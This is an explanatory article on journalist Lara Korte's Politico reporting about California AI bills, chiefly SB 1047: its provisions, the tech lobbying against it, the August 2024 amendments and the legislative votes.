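# Lara Korte's Politico reporting on SB 1047 and Sacramento tech lobbying

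## Who is Lara Korte, and what was her job in Sacramento?

Lara Korte is an American journalist who covered California politics from March 2022 to December 2024 for Politico, a news organization that specializes in government and campaigns. She co-wrote California Playbook, its morning newsletter on the state's politics. While she was there, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. The bill would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, so the bill drew the kind of lobbying that usually goes to Washington, and reporters who normally covered the budget and elections also wrote about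 AI catastrophe.

Korte came to the subject from politics. According to her Politico staff biography, *Lara Korte*, she took up journalism after a high school English teacher steered her away from fiction. She studied political science and journalism at the University of Kansas, where she became editor-in-chief of the student newspaper, the University Daily Kansan. One of her teachers, Thomas (2026), writes in *Pentagon fires Kansas journalist at Stars and Stripes* that she produced more than 200 articles for the paper, on topics including campus sexual assault, fraternity hazing, white nationalism and the university's budget. "It's where I grew a spine," she told him. She also interned at four newspapers, including The Cincinnati Enquirer, where she worked on a project about the opioid epidemic that won a Pulitzer Prize.

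Korte graduated in 2019 and covered higher education for the Austin American-Statesman in Texas, then state politics for The Sacramento Bee, the daily paper of California's capital. In March 2022, Ahmed (2022) announced in *Korte joins Politico to co-author California Playbook* that she was taking her next job. Her new co-author, Jeremy White, had been on Politico's California team since 2018.

The date of her departure is a little less certain. Exa's *Lara Korte* (2026), a profile compiled automatically by a search company, lists her as leaving Politico in December 2024 and starting the same month at Stars and Stripes, the newspaper for the US military. There she became Middle East correspondent, based in Germany. Stars and Stripes' *Lara Korte*, her biography at that paper, describes her as "helming" California Playbook, but Politico's term, "co-author", better describes how the newsletter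 worked.

In a matter unrelated to California, the Pentagon, which partly funds Stars and Stripes, moved on August 21, 2026 to dismiss Korte from the newspaper along with its publisher, Max Lederer, and editor-in-chief, Erik Slavin. Korte and Slavin said the notices cited insubordination, according to CBS News' *Pentagon moves to fire publisher and editor of Stars and Stripes*; both had defended the paper's editorial independence in a CBS interview that aired in July. All three sued on August 27, alleging a First Amendment violation. Their lawyers say in Lawyers for Good Government's *L4GG Sues Pentagon to Halt Retaliatory Firings* that on August 12, the day after the paper published a critical report on conditions aboard the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, Pentagon officials told Lederer to start firing the other two. The government responded that the notices were complete five days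 before that report came out and that employees on paid leave were suffering no irreparable harm, according to Law & Crime's *Judge quickly turns down 'complaint' about Pentagon's 'cruel bait-and-switch'* (2026). Outside court, the Pentagon confirmed the firings to CJR for *Stars and Stripes and Lawsuits* (2026) and pointed to an open letter in which Lederer's new deputy, a serving Navy officer, promised editorially independent journalism. On September 4, federal judge Trevor McFadden refused to block the dismissals, reasoning that Korte and Slavin had spoken as part of their official duties and not as private citizens, as Kunzelman (2026) reported in *Judge refuses to block Pentagon from firing Stars and Stripes staffers*. That ruling settled only the request for an emergency order. The suit continued, and the plaintiffs' lawyers hoped to strengthen it through discovery, the stage at which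 each side must hand over evidence.

### The newsletter and its bylines

Politico emails California Playbook free on weekday mornings and also posts it on its website. Its core readers are the legislators, aides, lobbyists, campaign consultants, agency staff and other reporters who work in or near the state Capitol. Many of the people mentioned in an issue will read it before their first meeting of the day. The writers explain little, because they can assume that a reader knows who chairs which committee and who fell out with whom last session. A lobbyist who tells Playbook that a bill is in trouble may be describing the vote count or trying to change it, since the undecided legislators are on the mailing list.

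An issue usually opens with a few hundred words on the day's main political story, often with reporting that has not appeared elsewhere. Shorter items follow, some only a paragraph long. The issue may also include a few questions and answers from an interview with an official or an advocate. It then links to other outlets' stories, with a line on each, and reports who has changed jobs. An afternoon edition, California Playbook PM, covers later developments.

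Paid messages from a sponsor, labeled as advertising, appear between the items. Old issues need some care because the sponsor can be a company or trade group with business before the legislators who subscribe, and the label is easily lost when someone copies the text out of the email. The journalists don't write these messages, so a sponsor's claim about a bill is not part of Politico's reporting on it.

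In this format, a lead item on a subject like AI has room for a conflict, a few voices and perhaps one new fact, but not for the definition of a covered model, SB 1047's term for an AI model large enough to fall under the bill. That definition changed as the bill progressed. The format is useful for establishing timing, because the date of each issue is the latest by which an objection, deal or rumor reported in it was circulating in Sacramento.

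Korte wrote nearly all of her AI coverage with other reporters. The byline at the top of an issue names its authors and covers everything below it except advertising and anything credited separately. Neither the byline nor the order of the names shows which author reported which item. A contributor line, normally "with help from" followed by one or more names, credits reporters who supplied a part of the issue, such as an interview, a quote from a hearing, or sometimes an entire item.

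If a Playbook issue leads with a scoop about SB 1047 and lists Korte and a colleague in the byline and a third reporter in the contributor line, any of the three may have got the scoop. "Korte and her co-author reported" is a fair description, but "Korte revealed" claims more than anyone outside the newsroom can know. When an item ends with a reporter's name, that reporter gets the credit for it. Playbook also previews longer stories by other Politico journalists, who get the credit for those stories even if Korte wrote the newsletter summary. When her name appears only in the contributor line of someone else's article, she might have supplied most of the reporting or one sentence of it.

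### Her reporting and her opinions

Korte wrote about AI as a political reporter. Her Politico biography gives her beat as state politics, and in her Exa profile she lists her interests as politics, human rights and government accountability. None of her published biographies puts her on either side of the argument over whether advanced AI could cause a disaster. This is expected, since news reporters by convention keep their views on pending bills out of print. She discussed her career and her trade at length in SacTown Talks' *Interview with Lara Korte* (2023), but that podcast episode is from September 5, 2023, five months before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

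Korte gave her own opinion about the press in 2026, when she told Thomas that public money for outlets such as PBS and Stars and Stripes expressed American values on free speech. Her remarks are evidence of what she thinks about journalism, but they don't indicate a position on AI.

It would also be a mistake to infer a reporter's view on the bill from the Playbook items. Quotations and attributed paraphrases express what the speaker said. The rest is the reporters' own characterization, and a newsletter like this has plenty of it, often in a breezy tone: a senator has had a bad week, an amendment is a concession, a tech company has blinked. These judgments can be wrong, but they are about who is winning. A reporter can write that opponents have momentum while supporting the bill, opposing it, or having no view on it. When an item has a joint byline, its judgments belong to both reporters.

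### How a bill moves through Sacramento

Most of Playbook's reporting on SB 1047 was tied to steps in the legislative calendar, which have their own vocabulary. California's legislature has a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly. "SB" stands for Senate Bill, which means the bill began in the Senate. The legislator who introduces a bill is its author. In Sacramento, a sponsor is an outside group that helps draft and promote the bill, which confuses people used to Congress, where the sponsor is the legislator.

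A new bill goes first to one or more policy committees that handle its subject, such as the judiciary committee for questions of legal liability. Before the hearing, committee staff publish an analysis that explains the text and lists the organizations that have registered support or opposition. These analyses are the first place to look when checking a news report about who supported or opposed a bill. At the hearing, a few main witnesses speak for several minutes each, and everyone else gives their name, organization and position at the microphone. The committee can pass the bill or stop it. Often the chair wants changes, and the bill's author accepts them to get the votes.

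A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the house's appropriations committee, which places it on the suspense file if the cost exceeds a threshold. The threshold is low ($150,000 in the Assembly), so most substantial bills end up there. Twice a year, in May and August, each appropriations committee takes up its whole file in a single hearing. The chair quickly reads out the results for hundreds of bills, without testimony. Some bills pass unchanged, and others pass with amendments whose text appears only later. The rest die, usually without a public explanation. Legislative leaders and committee staff decide the results privately beforehand, so a reporter with good sources can learn things at this stage that no public document contains.

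The full house votes next. An ordinary bill needs votes from a majority of all members, 21 in the Senate and 41 in the Assembly, regardless of how many are present. Abstaining therefore hurts a bill as much as voting no, without putting a "no" on the legislator's record. In 2024, bills had to pass their first house by May 24.

The second house then repeats the process with its own policy committees, suspense file and floor vote. In 2024 the deadlines were July 3 for policy committees, August 16 for appropriations and August 31 for the floor, with a recess of about a month between the first two. Since 2016 the state constitution has required the final text to be public for 72 hours before the last vote, so any deal on wording had to be in print by about August 28.

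If the second house changes a bill, the bill returns to the first house for a concurrence vote, in which members accept or reject the changes but can't add new ones. SB 1047 needed this vote because Wiener amended it heavily in the Assembly. A senator who had backed the bill in May was voting on a rather different text in August, so the two Senate tallies measure support for different versions of the bill.

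The governor acts last, and he can sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without his signature. He has 12 days to decide during most of the session, but for bills that reached him at the end of August 2024, the deadline was September 30. Two thirds of both houses can override a veto, but the legislature has not done so since around 1980, so in practice his decision is final. Lobbyists focus on the governor and the people around him during these weeks. With no hearings or votes to cover, reporters depend on what those people are willing to tell them. Newsom took almost all of the time he had to decide on SB 1047. When the governor vetoes a bill, he also sends the legislature a message setting out his objections, which is the only written explanation he is required to give.

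## What did she report as California began to regulate AI?

Korte was writing about AI regulation four months before SB 1047 existed. In October 2023, she and Dustin Gardiner, by then her co-author on Playbook, published *California's next tech showdown*. They described a legislature that had made "a few faltering attempts" on AI that year and was preparing to try again. They presented AI as the next subject for regulation after digital privacy and social media, on which California had already passed standard-setting laws.

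One of the bills that had faltered was AB 331, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assemblymember from the Bay Area. It dealt with software already in use. *Automated decision tools* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, describes the bill's targets as systems that make, or largely control, decisions about things like housing, education, employment and health care. Such systems can pick up biases from their data and treat people differently without good reason, which is called "algorithmic discrimination." According to Capitol Weekly's *AB 331 a lesson for future regulation of automated decision tools*, the bill would have required impact assessments and notices, and let people sue.

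### Bauer-Kahan's case for a narrow bill

Playbook led with an interview with Bauer-Kahan on November 1, 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. That issue, *The race to regulate AI*, has a joint byline (Korte and Gardiner, 2023), but Politico also ran a version as an article under Korte's name alone (Korte, 2023). The interview is therefore one of the few pieces from this period that a reader can credit mainly to her.

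Bauer-Kahan chose a modest goal after watching other AI bills fail. In five years on the Assembly's privacy committee, she had seen its former chair, Edwin Chau, bring several, and she said every one failed over how to define AI. She focused on discrimination in important decisions, which she called "the lowest-hanging fruit," reasoning that everyone already agreed it was wrong. A larger bill would be much harder, she said, because nobody really knew where the technology was going. Three months later, Wiener took nearly the opposite approach with a bill about models that nobody had built yet.

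Bauer-Kahan wanted California to act before Congress did. She accepted that companies would struggle with different rules in every state and saw the benefit of a single system, but she didn't trust Washington to produce one fast enough. She had hoped that other states would copy AB 331 and make it a national standard, and thought another state might set a worse one if California waited. But a state law only reduces the patchwork of rules if other states copy it, and otherwise adds to it. Korte and Gardiner also asked whether AI legislation would need the threat of a ballot initiative, as privacy legislation had. Bauer-Kahan thought voters would act if legislators didn't, and mentioned a poll in which 90 percent of Californians wanted AI regulated, but didn't say whose poll it was.

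Asked why AB 331 had failed, she blamed the budget. The bill had disappeared into what she called "the black hole of appropriations" after every Democrat on the policy committees voted for it, and enforcing it would have meant building expertise that state agencies lacked. Her explanation is at best partial. Bloomberg Law's *California Kills AI Bills but Social Media Restrictions Advance* reported that the Assembly Appropriations Committee killed the bill amid intense opposition from business groups. *California's Work on AI Laws Stalls Amid Fiscal, Tech Concerns*, a second Bloomberg Law article, by Wu, cited both a $32 billion deficit and pushback from business. The two explanations are compatible, since a committee that has to drop bills to save money can start with the ones that powerful groups dislike.

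The published interview has no follow-up question about that opposition, although the introduction mentions that AB 331 had drawn the attention of tech companies and industry groups. Politico edited the conversation for length, so the reporters may have asked one. Two months earlier, their Politico colleague Bordelon (2023) had reported that software lobbyists were also "helping shape the state's main AI bill." The bill was presumably Bauer-Kahan's, since her office reposted his article on her official website.

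She promised Korte that AB 331 would be back, and on February 15, 2024, she introduced AB 2930. *Automated decision tools* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyzes the new bill, whose synopsis is nearly identical to the old one's. By then she chaired that committee. She withdrew the bill later that year after amendments had narrowed it to employment, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. California eventually acted on employment. In 2026 the legislature passed SB 947, which Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe as a ban on firing or disciplining workers solely on the output of an automated system. That autumn Newsom signed limits on AI in firing and workplace surveillance, according to Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor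 most of what it demanded*. These measures came about three years after AB 331 and covered only part of what it proposed.

On December 5, 2023, Playbook returned to AI with *Artificial intelligence faces its Sacramento moment* (White, Gardiner and Korte, 2023), which predicted that AI would be the Capitol's big issue of 2024. The issue credits the item's reporting to Jeremy White, so the forecast is his more than Korte's. It was a good forecast, anticipating that legislators would be determined not to repeat their slowness on social media, would fight many of the same companies, and would have to bring along a governor described as "an innovation evangelist." The dangers it listed were job loss, election disruption and "apocalyptic gray goo", a science-fiction scenario about runaway nanomachines. The item treated catastrophe as a joke, but by February catastrophic risk was the subject of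 a bill.

### What SB 1047 required when Wiener introduced it

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and Playbook led with it on February 12 under the title *A brewing battle over AI*. The issue presented Wiener's case and an objection from Chamber of Progress, a tech trade group, and described Sacramento's tech lobby as growing stronger.

Wiener began, as Bauer-Kahan's colleagues often did, with social media, which legislators regretted letting grow unchecked. In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, he added that Congress was paralyzed and Biden's executive order might not last. He had endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. He insisted that the bill created no new obligations for startups, because a model big enough to fall under it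 would cost more than $100 million to train.

A month later, Politico's subscription service for policy professionals published a bill analysis by Eric He (2024), *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*, which lists Korte as a contributor. The analysis mostly explains, carefully, how the bill would work, and readers can check it against the text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). "Systems" in the bill's title became "Models" in March.

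A covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or arithmetic steps, over the whole training run. The bill also regulated large computing clusters, which it defined as able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum throughout, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations, a tenth as much. He chose 10^26, the number Biden's order also used, because tests on existing models showed warning signs, though no hazardous capabilities yet.

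SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, however little computing power it had used. Wiener wanted the law to keep up as training became more efficient, but this provision meant that a developer couldn't be certain whether its model was covered just by counting operations.

The harms were deliberately extreme. A "hazardous capability" was one that would make any of these significantly easier to cause:

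- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- $500 million in damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of comparable severity

Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out such a capability, with a margin for error and allowing for later modifications. If so, it certified this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it could train the model only if it had cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol in place, and no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model and try again to make the determination. A model that still didn't qualify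 could go on the market with safeguards, subject to the same limit on unreasonable risk.

A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would receive the certificates, write guidance and charge fees to cover its costs. The bill would also create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but only if the legislature budgeted money for it. The state was facing a large deficit.

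Only the attorney general could sue. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for each later one. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding labor, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one, or $70 million for three violations. Eric He's analysis presents the percentages as flat fines, but the bill's wording is "not exceeding". It also gives developers four days to report a safety incident, but the bill gave them 72 hours. Both errors are minor, though compliance work would require the bill's text.

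The analysis is strongest on the bill's origins. Of the three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the most input on the regulations, Economic Security California worked mainly on CalCompute, and Encode Justice, a youth group, did much of the advocacy. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told Politico that they had discussed including a right for individuals to sue, as AB 331 had, but left it out. The analysis also suggests that regulating models that didn't exist yet might soften the opposition, since no company would have to change a current product.

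### The derivative-model objection

Opposition still came quickly. Chamber of Progress condemned the bill as a "blow to competition", and its complaint about derivative models is the most specific argument in the early coverage. Politico gives only short versions of it. In the March analysis, Todd O'Boyle, the group's technology policy director, objects to "differential treatment" that burdens startups, but the article doesn't explain how it would. His letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee three days earlier, Chamber of Progress' *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), explains the reasoning.

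SB 1047 defined a derivative model as a copy of an existing model, modified or not, or a combination of a model with other software. The safety determination and the duties that followed from it applied only to covered models that were not derivative. A company that wanted a very capable model would therefore have no determination to make if it adapted one that somebody else had already trained, but would face the whole procedure if it trained its own from scratch. O'Boyle inferred that fewer companies would train their own, that the existing large models would become more entrenched, and that everyone building applications would have less choice and higher costs.

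The first half of this is an accurate reading of the bill, but the claim about who gains has problems. The text didn't exempt incumbents as such. If Google or OpenAI trained a new model from scratch above the threshold, it had the same duties as a newcomer. Only a handful of companies could afford to do that, so the duties would have fallen on incumbents first. A startup training a smaller, less capable model had no duties. Eric He's analysis reaches the opposite conclusion about derivative models, that they would mostly be smaller ones made by startups. The definition doesn't mention company size, so it supports neither claim directly, but startups adapt someone else's model far more often than they spend $100 million on their own.

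O'Boyle also wrote that the bill offered no rationale for the different treatment. The text doesn't state one, but it is easy to infer from the original developer's other duties. That developer had to guard against critical harms from derivatives of its model as well, and to set reasonable requirements for the people who made them. The bill placed the responsibility on the company that had trained the original model. Later, on a campaign page called *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, Chamber of Progress gave as an example of the unfairness that the original developer would also have to report safety incidents involving derivative versions. This would be a real burden, but mostly for developers whose models many others had adapted, and those are mainly the established ones.

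The February text supported a better argument because it set no limit on how much a company could change a model and still call the result derivative. A company with a large model from before the law could have kept training it with enormous amounts of additional computing power and argued that the result was a modified copy. A newcomer with no model of its own would have had to start from someone else's to do the same. It is doubtful that a court would have accepted this argument, but the gap was real, and later amendments added a limit.

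Another early objection gained more support in Sacramento. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers were in a catch-22, because they had to declare a model safe before training it but couldn't test it without training it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for the April 2 hearing, answers that the bill required developers only to determine *whether* they could make the declaration, and that most developers probably couldn't. Politico's March analysis described this requirement correctly. After the committee passed the bill, CalChamber (2024) was still telling its members that developers would have to make the determination before training. An amended text from April, reproduced in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), replaced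 "require" with "authorize" and renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", which made the optional part clearer.

### Was the tech lobby growing stronger?

When Playbook made that judgment in February, the bill had little public opposition. Chamber of Progress opposed it, but TechNet, a larger trade group, said it looked forward to working with Wiener. According to Eric He's analysis, Amazon and Apple helped fund both groups.

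The judgment proved accurate as a forecast, though. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED, and TechNet later joined the opponents. By the end of the session, more than 150 organizations and individuals opposed SB 1047, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one, according to a Senate tally cited in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Such a tally counts a two-person startup the same as a venture capital firm, so it is a better measure of how widespread the opposition was than of its power to influence votes.

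## What did the coverage show about lobbying and the amendments?

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, 2024, after three committees had approved it with no votes against, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). A coalition of industry groups had opposed the bill in a May 8 letter, arguing that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, posted the letter online. The Senate Appropriations Committee passed the bill 5–0 eight days after the letter.

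The fight had moved to the Assembly and become much louder by June 21, 2024, when Politico published *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*. This Playbook issue, whose sign-off lists Gardiner and Korte, broke the news that Y Combinator, the startup investor behind Airbnb and DoorDash, opposed the bill. More than 140 founders had signed its letter to the chairs of two Assembly committees. The issue also described Y Combinator's tactic of presenting the bill as a threat to small companies, which its head of public policy called "Little Tech," even though the bill applied to the biggest models.

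The founders' most alarming claim was that they could go to jail. Developers had to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were following the safety rules, and the founders argued that any misuse of their software could therefore make them criminals. Wiener told Playbook that this was "completely and utterly untrue." The newsletter printed the claim and the denial without explaining which was right. Perjury requires a knowing lie, so a developer who described its tests honestly wouldn't commit it if a stranger later misused the model. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* explained that the penalty was for lying about a model's design or testing. Few of the founders would have had to certify anything, because by June the bill was to cover only models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to the California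 Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### Who opposed the bill, and how

Korte's fullest account of the opposition is *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, which she wrote with Jeremy White after the veto, with contributions from Mohar Chatterjee. It names Meta and OpenAI as opponents, along with the wealthy investors Marc Andreessen, Y Combinator's Garry Tan, and Ron Conway, who had previously supported both Newsom and Wiener. Tech workers attacked the bill on social media. At a Y Combinator event in July, founders grilled Wiener, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, made a surprise appearance to denounce the bill. Wiener told the audience he would be open to dropping the proposed Frontier Model Division, according to The Markup.

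Other outlets support this account and name more opponents. Google and Microsoft also sent legislators long letters, The Markup reported, and Pluribus News counted San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, among the opponents. The venture capital industry's national association, NVCA (2024), wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 6. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected as a nonprofit that builds on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. In Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, its president said that a developer could test a model properly and still be liable after somebody else modified it. Meta, which gives away its Llama models, made much the same argument.

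Anthropic (2024), a San Francisco company that trains large models, gave a counterargument in a letter to the committee on July 23. Courts wouldn't blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on its laptop, because it couldn't have prevented the attack. An AI model, however, can in principle learn to refuse, so the company that trains it should have some duty to try to teach it to. This is persuasive for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but less so for one that anyone can download, because users can train the refusals out. The open-source objection was therefore stronger than the one about jail, and it came from people with no covered model as well as from Meta.

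White and Korte's claim about lobbying firms may well be true, but it is harder to check. They report that opponents hired "blue-chip" firms and that some of the firms' principals had ties to Newsom, but they name no firm, client or principal. California's lobbying reports can confirm who hired whom. Pluribus News used such reports to show Meta and Snap responding to a different bill that year, on social media companies' liability for harm to children. But the reports give a client's total spending for each quarter without dividing it among bills, and they don't record personal ties, so readers have to rely on White and Korte's account.

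### The House Democrats step in

*Sacramento's AI fight goes national* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024), published on August 8, led with a letter that Representative Zoe Lofgren had sent Wiener the day before. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Korte and Gardiner called the letter an "unusual step", and Lofgren (2024) herself wrote in it that she rarely gave the legislature her views on state bills and hadn't expected this one to move quickly.

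She thought the science of testing AI for danger was too young to write into law, since many of the standards the bill relied on didn't exist yet. She also complained that it dealt with hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and that its "kill switches" would deter entrepreneurs from building on a model its developer could turn off. The last point is weak, because a company that hosts a model can already cut its customers off and, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, the shutdown duty didn't extend to copies outside the developer's control. The same legislature was also considering a bill on discrimination that week, Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930. The immaturity of the testing was a more serious problem, and Anthropic, which took the dangers seriously, had raised it too.

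Wiener's August 11 reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), disputed several of Lofgren's claims and argued that innovation and safety were complementary. Two days later, California Playbook PM described the two main AI bills as running into "cost questions and congressional concerns." The cost questions were about AB 2930. The Senate Appropriations Committee had estimated that it would cost billions of dollars, while Bauer-Kahan told Politico that the specific costs in the analysis added up to tens of millions. The congressional concerns were about Wiener's bill, which Ro Khanna, another Silicon Valley Democrat, had joined Lofgren in opposing that day. Bauer-Kahan called it "cute" that the two opposed state legislation while getting nothing done themselves. There is no basis for crediting the Playbook item to Korte.

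On August 15, the day of the suspense hearing, Lofgren, Khanna and six other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, on August 19. They credited Wiener with "great improvements" but still wanted the bill stopped. They said they had often defended California's laws, including those on privacy, against federal preemption, but thought the state should defer to the federal government on this issue. White and Korte add that Lofgren personally contacted other legislators before a key vote. The letters are public, but the account of her private contacts relies on the two reporters' sources.

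### The supporters' campaign

Supporters also wrote letters. On the same day as Lofgren's letter, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) told Newsom and the leaders of both houses that SB 1047 was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and involved no licensing, in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. The other two signers were AI researcher Stuart Russell and law professor Lawrence Lessig. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, backed the bill despite having called Wiener an "utter scumbag", and Hollywood celebrities urged Newsom to sign it. White and Korte cover the researchers, Musk and Hollywood in two sentences and name none of the celebrities. They give more space to two of the bill's sponsors. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety told them that the dispute had begun as "an intra-tech fight" and ended as a fight with an industry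 unused to substantive regulation.

The June 21 Playbook reported a poll in which 77 percent of likely voters supported SB 1047, and disclosed that the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, had commissioned it. The disclosure matters because few voters follow a state bill closely, and their answers depend heavily on how the pollster describes it. Still, the public didn't visibly side with the opponents. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, told Pluribus News that venture capitalists had mobilized a network of AI companies, and that the resulting campaign was out of proportion to public feeling.

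The bill's whistleblower protections drew little criticism. They were expanded in June on the recommendation of Bauer-Kahan's committee, after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google published a letter asking for such protections. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of breaking its own safety procedures, supported the bill partly because of these protections. The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about them in their letters. Lofgren supported them, but Anthropic thought they were too broad.

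### What changed on August 15

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 by 11 votes to 3. By one lobbyist's count, it rejected about a third of the bills on its suspense file that day. That afternoon's Playbook PM listed the AI bills among those that passed. Korte is one of four reporters credited as contributors to its rundown. The rundown explains the cuts to AB 2930, which would no longer apply to state and local agencies or be enforced by the attorney general, but not the changes to SB 1047.

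The most detailed guide to the amendments is Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. As a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, he had an interest in making the changes sound reasonable, but Anthropic's reading of the amended bill agrees with his on the main points.

The amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division and gave three of its duties to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold for covered models, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. A Board of Frontier Models, expanded from five members to nine, would oversee this work. The amendments increased state power in one respect, because the agency's rules for auditors would be binding, whereas the Division could only have issued guidance.

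The earlier text let the attorney general seek penalties for a violation even if no one was harmed. The amended bill allowed them only if the violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, so a developer that skipped its tests without causing either would face no penalty. The attorney general could still seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, before any harm occurred, but would have to show a threat of irreparable injury.

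The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury. Developers would send the attorney general "statements of compliance" instead of sworn certificates. Lying in a statement could still break existing laws on submitting false documents to a public agency, but SB 1047 would create no new crime.

The subtlest amendment changed the standard of care. The earlier text required measures that gave "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't cause a catastrophe, which is a promise about the result. The amended bill required "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence cases. This concerns the developer's conduct, so a developer can meet it even if a catastrophe occurs. The bill listed factors for judging this, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol. The new wording was easier to apply because nobody knew how to guarantee a powerful model's behavior, but it left more to argue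 about in court after a disaster.

Two smaller amendments addressed complaints from the spring. The first exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune (further train) an existing covered model from a developer's duties. This set a dividing line between a modified model and a new one, which the February text lacked. The second required developers to specify their tests before releasing a model instead of before training it, which resolved part of the catch-22 that business groups had complained about.

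### How much Anthropic got

Many of these changes followed Anthropic's July letter, in which the company offered to support the bill only if the legislature made every change on a long list. The table compares the company's main requests with the amended bill.

| Anthropic's request | Result in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, but another agency took over three of its duties |
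| Limit enforcement before harm | Largely met; injunctions remained |
| Make the quality of a safety protocol count in judging reasonable care | Met |
| Remove references to perjury | Met |
| Drop uniform pricing rules for computing and models | Met |
| Let developers publish redacted safety protocols | Met; the attorney general could request the full text |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly met, with a flat $10 million |
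| Drop the duty of cloud companies to identify large customers | Not met |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report a safety incident | Not met |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Mostly not met; contractors got simpler rules |

Wiener's amendments weakened enforcement more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state act, without waiting for harm, against a company that failed to publish or follow a safety protocol or made false statements about one. Under the amendments, as Calvin describes them, such a company would face civil penalties only if its violation caused harm or an imminent risk. The changes therefore didn't simply follow Anthropic's terms, and the company didn't always want the weaker rule. On the Division, Anthropic itself had proposed that the Government Operations Agency be able to raise the threshold, but it hadn't proposed binding rules for auditors.

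On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now "halfway" between the original and the company's own version. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but that Anthropic wasn't certain. Anthropic's position was favorable but not an endorsement, and White and Korte describe it carefully, reporting only that Wiener had worked with the company on amendments. Amodei also blamed the bill's proponents for some of the opposition, because they had realized too late how much unnecessary burdens would hurt their cause.

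The amendments persuaded few of the organized opponents. OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws. Wiener replied that he would welcome a strong federal law but didn't expect one soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Two days later, a business coalition declared the bill beyond repair in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024). Some people who wanted regulation thought Wiener had conceded too much. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), in *California SB 1047*, blamed the tech lobby for turning "a watchdog into a lapdog."

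### The floor votes

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, seven more votes than it needed, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Speaker Rivas voted for it despite Lofgren and Eshoo's letter. Evan Low, who was running for Eshoo's seat in Congress, voted against it. Nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted no, and two Republicans voted yes. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9.

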